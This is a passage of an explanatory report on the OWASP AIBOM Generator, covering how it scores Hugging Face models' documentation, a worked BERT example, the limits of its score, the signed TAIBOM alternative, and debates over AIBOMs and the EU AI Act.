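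They presented the AIBOM Generator on 28 April 2025, at the Tiger Team's workshop during the conference. It is a free, open-source program that produces an AIBOM for a model on Hugging Face. Oakley said they started with that site because so many organisations get their models there. She also said that an AIBOM should ideally come from the model's provider, who can write it while developing the model. The generator is therefore a stopgap, limited to what the provider has chosen to publish.

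Oakley called it the first open-source tool of its kind. SC Media's *AIBOM generator finds new home at OWASP to boost AI transparency* repeats the claim, but it is not independent confirmation because SC Media produced the article in partnership with the OWASP project that now runs the tool.

### The move to OWASP

Oakley and Raidman first released the generator under the name Aetheris AI. In December 2025 they gave it to OWASP's GenAI Security Project. OWASP's announcement, *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025), gives the main reason as open governance, which lets outsiders help decide which fields the tool looks for and how it scores them. OWASP also promised a handbook on using AIBOMs in compliance work and incident response.

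Raidman wrote in July 2026 that he and Oakley lead the OWASP AIBOM Initiative and that he maintains the generator with its members. An OWASP page instead lists Sonu Kumar and Jason Ross as initiative leads. That page may be out of date, or Kumar and Ross may lead a different group. OWASP hosts at least two separate AIBOM efforts, as Friedman and Leiserson note, and outsiders easily confuse them.

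The project is small, but people use it. In early 2026, OWASP's copy of the code on Hugging Face had four contributors and 41 recorded changes. A counter on the website of Aetheris AI's *AI SBOM Generator* once stood at 72 generated files, and the counter on OWASP's site has reached 3,085. The OWASP counter probably includes repeated runs on the same model, so the number of users could be much lower.

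### From model ID to score

A user pastes in a model's Hugging Face ID (an account name and a model name), and the generator looks for 29 pieces of information. According to Aetheris AI's *AI SBOM Generator API Documentation*, the generator starts with the data that Hugging Face supplies to other programs, such as the licence and descriptive tags. It also reads the model card, a document published with the model that describes its use, training data, limits and test results. It takes technical details from configuration files and searches the README file, which usually contains the card, for information that the publisher wrote as ordinary prose.

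If a field is still empty, the generator may infer a value from context or insert a placeholder. It assigns each value a confidence level and leaves low-confidence values out of the model's completeness score. Finally, it writes the AIBOM as a CycloneDX 1.6 file and reports the score, out of 100, with suggestions for improving it.

The points are divided as follows.

| Category | Fields | Points |
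|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 4 | 20 |
| Metadata | 5 | 20 |
| Basic facts about the model | 5 | 20 |
| Model card | 14 | 30 |
| External references | 1 | 10 |

Aetheris AI's documentation also describes a second layer of weights that counts critical fields three times as much as supplementary ones and important fields twice as much, but its sample result doesn't use them. The sample model, DeepSeek-R1, has two of the 14 model-card fields and gets 4.3 points for them, which is 2/14 of 30. The other categories are scored the same way, for a total of 62.3. This documentation dates from about July 2025, and OWASP has since said it is working on the scoring, so the weights may have changed.

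On these figures, the download address, which is the only external reference, is worth 10 points, while each model-card field is worth about 2.1. A publisher therefore gets more credit for the download address than for describing the model's training, limitations, safety assessment and use of personal data combined.

### A worked example: BERT

OWASP's instruction page, *AIBOM Generator*, uses google-bert/bert-base-uncased as its example. In 2018, Google released BERT, a language model that predicts missing words in a sentence. The page gives the command to run but not its output, so the entries below are what the generator should find, based on its documentation, the tags and files on Hugging Face's *bert-base-uncased* page, and copies of the model card.

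| Field | Probable entry for BERT | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| bomFormat, specVersion | CycloneDX, 1.6 | Generator |
| serialNumber, version | Identifier and version of the AIBOM file | Generator |
| primaryPurpose | Fill-mask (predicting hidden words) | Tag |
| suppliedBy | google-bert | Account name |
| domain | Possibly inferred | Context |
| standardCompliance, autonomyType | Probably missing | None |
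| name | bert-base-uncased | Model ID |
| type | Machine-learning model | Generator |
| purl (a standard package identifier) | pkg:huggingface/google-bert/bert-base-uncased | Model ID |
| description | Pretrained English-language model | Model card |
| licenses | Apache 2.0 | Tag |
| typeOfModel | BERT | Configuration file |
| hyperparameter | Technical settings | Configuration file |
| limitation | Predictions can be biased | Model card |
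| informationAboutTraining | BookCorpus and English Wikipedia | Model card |
| informationAboutApplication | Instructions for using the model | Model card |
| metric, modelDataPreprocessing | Depends on the text search | Model card |
| energyConsumption, energyQuantity, energyUnit | Probably missing | None |
| safetyRiskAssessment, modelExplainability | Probably missing | None |
| metricDecisionThreshold, useSensitivePersonalInformation | Probably missing | None |
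| downloadLocation | The model's Hugging Face page | Model ID |

If scored with the simple arithmetic used in the DeepSeek sample, BERT would get 20 points for the required fields, 8 for metadata, 20 for basic facts, 10.7 for five model-card fields and 10 for the download address. The total would be about 69, at the top of the band that Aetheris AI calls "adequate". If the three doubtful fields also counted, the total would be 77, which is rated "good documentation with minor gaps".

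Several of these entries need checking, including the supplier, which is listed as "google-bert". According to Hugging Face's *BERT community* page, Hugging Face's own staff maintain this account, which holds old copies of the BERT models, but most readers would take the name to mean Google. Friedman and Leiserson's proposed list avoids this confusion with separate fields for a model's supplier and the organisation that created it.

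Google didn't write the model card either. The copy in DeepInfra's *BERT base model (uncased)* carries a disclaimer that Hugging Face's team wrote it because BERT's makers had not. The warning about bias, which also appears in the copy in Hugging Face's *BERT base model (uncased)*, therefore came from someone other than the developer. That may make it more candid, but the AIBOM fields don't record who made each statement.

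The training data is even harder to check. The card describes BookCorpus as a collection of 11,038 unpublished books. OSAI Index's *BERT*, an entry in an index that rates how open AI models are, lists BookCorpus as no longer available. It also rates the training data's licensing as unclear, although the model itself has an Apache 2.0 licence. A company that saw only "Apache 2.0" in the AIBOM could wrongly assume that the licence also covered the books.

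Users can also replace some entries. OWASP's instructions show how to run the generator on BERT with the name "My Custom BERT" and "Acme Corp" as the manufacturer. A company that has adapted a model can use this option to put its own name on the result, but the generator cannot check whether the company adapted the model.

### What the score leaves out

OWASP wrote that the generator helps teams understand how complete and "trustworthy" a model's documentation is, but the score measures only completeness. In the DeepSeek sample, the entry under limitations is "Model may have limitations in certain domains". That is true of every model, yet it earns the same credit as detailed test results would.

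The scale also starts well above zero. The generator itself supplies the four required fields. One of them, the format name, is marked "always_include" in the project's settings, which hsiangjenli quotes in the blog post *Introduction to SBOM, AIBOM and Their Tools*. The name, type, package identifier, supplier and download address follow from the model ID. Together these fields are worth 46 points, so a model with no documentation would score only a few points below the "basic" band, which starts at 50.

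Values inferred from context can raise the score further, because Aetheris AI rates them as medium confidence, which is enough for them to count. Aetheris AI's *AI SBOM Generator API Documentation*, an earlier version from the launch, includes a sample in which an optional AI model searches the published text for more information and raises the score from 65.5 to 85.2. Some of that gain may be legitimate, since a great deal of real documentation is in prose, but the score rises without the publisher disclosing anything new.

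The biggest gap for the camera manufacturer in the earlier example is that the 29 scored fields don't include the model's version, hash or lineage. The manufacturer needs all three to find every product containing a tampered model. The "version" field refers to the AIBOM file's version, not the model's. A model could score 100 and still be untraceable once someone had renamed or fine-tuned it.

The generator also does not test the model. An attacker could upload a tampered copy of the camera model with the original's card and configuration files, and the copy would score as well as the original. A low score is a reason to ask the publisher for more documentation, and a high score is a reason to read what is there, but even a high score is not evidence that the model is safe.

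In June 2025, at a meeting Raidman attended, the SBOM for AI Tiger Team discussed the poor quality of model cards and suggested a standard format that software could fill in automatically, perhaps from an AIBOM. This would make cards easier to compare but not more accurate, since the AIBOM would still depend on what the developer chose to put in it.

### Signed attestations

Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, researchers at the University of Oxford and the company NquiringMinds, have proposed a stricter design in *TAIBOM* (the "T" stands for "trusted"). They object that model cards are self-reported and that nobody can verify the cards' claims about training data. Gareth Richards, a representative of the British project, spoke to the Tiger Team in July 2025, and Raidman attended.

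In TAIBOM, a developer computes a hash for each dataset, piece of training code, configuration file and finished set of model weights, then signs each hash with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed a hash, and can recompute the hash to see whether the file has changed. Signed records also link the weights to the code and data used to produce them.

If the camera manufacturer's supplier had used this system and an attacker replaced the model after the supplier signed it, the new file's hash would not match and the manufacturer could reject it before installation. If a dataset later turned out to contain malicious images, the manufacturer could follow the links to every model trained on it. The AIBOM Generator's 29 fields do not let a manufacturer detect a replaced model or trace a dataset in this way.

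But a signature proves only that a particular party vouched for a particular file. A supplier can sign a false statement, and if someone poisons a dataset before it is first signed, the signature will still be valid. Safronov and colleagues concede that "trusted" does not mean "secure", and that their system depends on honest dataset providers and well-protected keys. They have not yet worked out how to withdraw trust from everything that depends on a bad component. Very large datasets are also a problem. For these they suggest signing samples, which could miss changes in the rest of the data.

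TAIBOM also requires far more work from developers, who must sign everything as they go. The generator requires nothing from them and works even on models whose developers stopped working on them years ago, such as BERT. The two could be combined by having the generator's readable summary point to signed records where a developer has made them.

### Raidman's arguments

Raidman has made his case for AI transparency mainly in the 2025 interview and in a July 2026 guide on Cybeats' website. He does not discuss AI alignment or catastrophic risk in either.

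In the interview, Raidman compared an SBOM to the ingredients label on food. He argued that companies buying software, or devices that run it, should be able to see what is in it, as shoppers can with food. *AI Bill of Materials (AIBOM)* (Raidman, 2026) extends the idea to models, datasets and their origins.

The comparison works better for software than for AI. Someone with a peanut allergy knows what to do with the word "peanuts", and a security team knows what to do with a vulnerable version of a library. It is much less clear what a buyer should do after learning that a model was trained on English Wikipedia. Friedman made a similar point in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Greater AI Supply Chain Transparency as GenAI Adoption Surges* (2025), saying that transparency has to mean something to the person looking at it. He and Leiserson add that a list of components can't capture how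 an AI system behaves at a given moment, especially if it uses outside tools and data while running.

Raidman also argued that the market was starting to demand these lists. He said large companies, including some in the Fortune 500, were telling him they would not buy a product without an SBOM. Some no doubt did tell him this, but people who talk to an SBOM vendor are more interested in SBOMs than most. Infosecurity Magazine cites a survey by the research firm Enterprise Strategy Group in which about 22% of organisations used SBOMs and another 4% planned to.

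Buyers of AI have less leverage. Friedman and Leiserson write that many of the largest developers treat their training data and model lineage as trade secrets, so this information is often missing for the most widely used models. A hospital can switch to another camera, but a company that has built its product around one of a few leading models can't easily drop that model just because a field is blank. Friedman and Leiserson think having suppliers declare these gaps could help make openness more normal, especially if buyers also press for it.

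His best argument is that companies benefit from looking inside their own products. He said an SBOM gives a company transparency into its own product before it gives customers any, so the company learns which components matter most and which problems are easy to fix. That benefit doesn't depend on buyers' demands or an agreed standard. As evidence, he cited a customer, probably the unnamed one in Cybeats' testimonials, who had saved hundreds of hours on each open-source project. That saving came from ordinary SBOMs, and he gave no figure for AI.

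A company could also get much of this benefit from an internal database, without producing an AIBOM. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that governments and large buyers begin by requiring suppliers to know what is in their AI systems and to answer questions about it in any format they choose. They admit that customers would have to take the supplier's word that the records exist.

### The EU AI Act and the order of work

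In his guide, Raidman names regulation first among the forces "turning AIBOMs from a research topic into a requirement". The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep technical documentation, and he calls an AIBOM "the practical, machine readable way to produce and maintain that evidence".

According to Friedman and Leiserson's summary, Annex IV of the act requires documentation of a system's architecture, software components, training methods, datasets, data origins and testing. But the act does not require an AIBOM, and a provider could comply with ordinary documents. An AIBOM could hold the lists of components and datasets, and would be easier to keep current than a long report. It is less suited to explaining how a company designed or tested a complete system. A file from the AIBOM Generator would cover even less, because it describes one downloaded model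 and relies on what the model's publisher reports.

Friedman and Leiserson want AIBOMs to become mandatory eventually, but they argue that people should first agree on what AIBOMs must contain. In a June 2026 memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, they write that no broadly accepted list of minimum contents exists yet. If governments demanded AIBOMs now, each customer might ask for something different. Suppliers could spend heavily on collecting data that nobody uses, or wait until the rules were clearer. Their model legislation would give an official 540 days to complete a list with outside experts and another 180 days to write it into purchasing rules.

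Friedman had put the worry more bluntly in August 2025, when he said he feared the industry would implement AIBOMs "before we know what it is". OWASP answers that the generator let people test ideas before the standards settled. That is reasonable for a free, voluntary tool, and trying to fill in 29 fields is a good way to discover which ones publishers leave blank, but it would be a poor reason to require those fields by law.

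Some specialists doubt that AI needs its own document. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Sajeeb Lohani of the security company Bugcrowd thinks AI dependencies belong in ordinary SBOMs. Oakley partly agrees. She said in the interview that the Tiger Team had switched to the name "AI SBOM" because people were mistaking the AIBOM for something separate from an SBOM. Raidman went back to "AIBOM" in his guide, though he advises companies to pair an AIBOM with an SBOM of the software that runs the model.

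He also has a commercial interest in the answer. The guide recommends creating AIBOMs with the free generator and then managing them in SBOM Studio, which can import the generator's files. Every company that starts producing AIBOMs is therefore a possible customer. The generator doesn't lock users in, since its code is open and other CycloneDX tools can read its files. Raidman still gains if regulators and buyers start requiring AIBOMs.
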